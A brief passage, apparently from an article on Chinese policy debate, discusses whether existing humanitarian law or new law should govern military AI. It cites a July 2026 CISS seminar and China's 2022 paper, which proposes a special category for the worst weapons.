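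The debate over whether to use existing law or write new law has also returned with military AI. At a CISS seminar in July 2026, participants including researchers from the Academy of Military Sciences and the UN's disarmament institute discussed whether existing law can regulate it. China's 2022 paper, like the Chinese version of Xu's article, allows for both existing and new law. It proposes a special category for the worst weapons and leaves the rest to existing humanitarian law.
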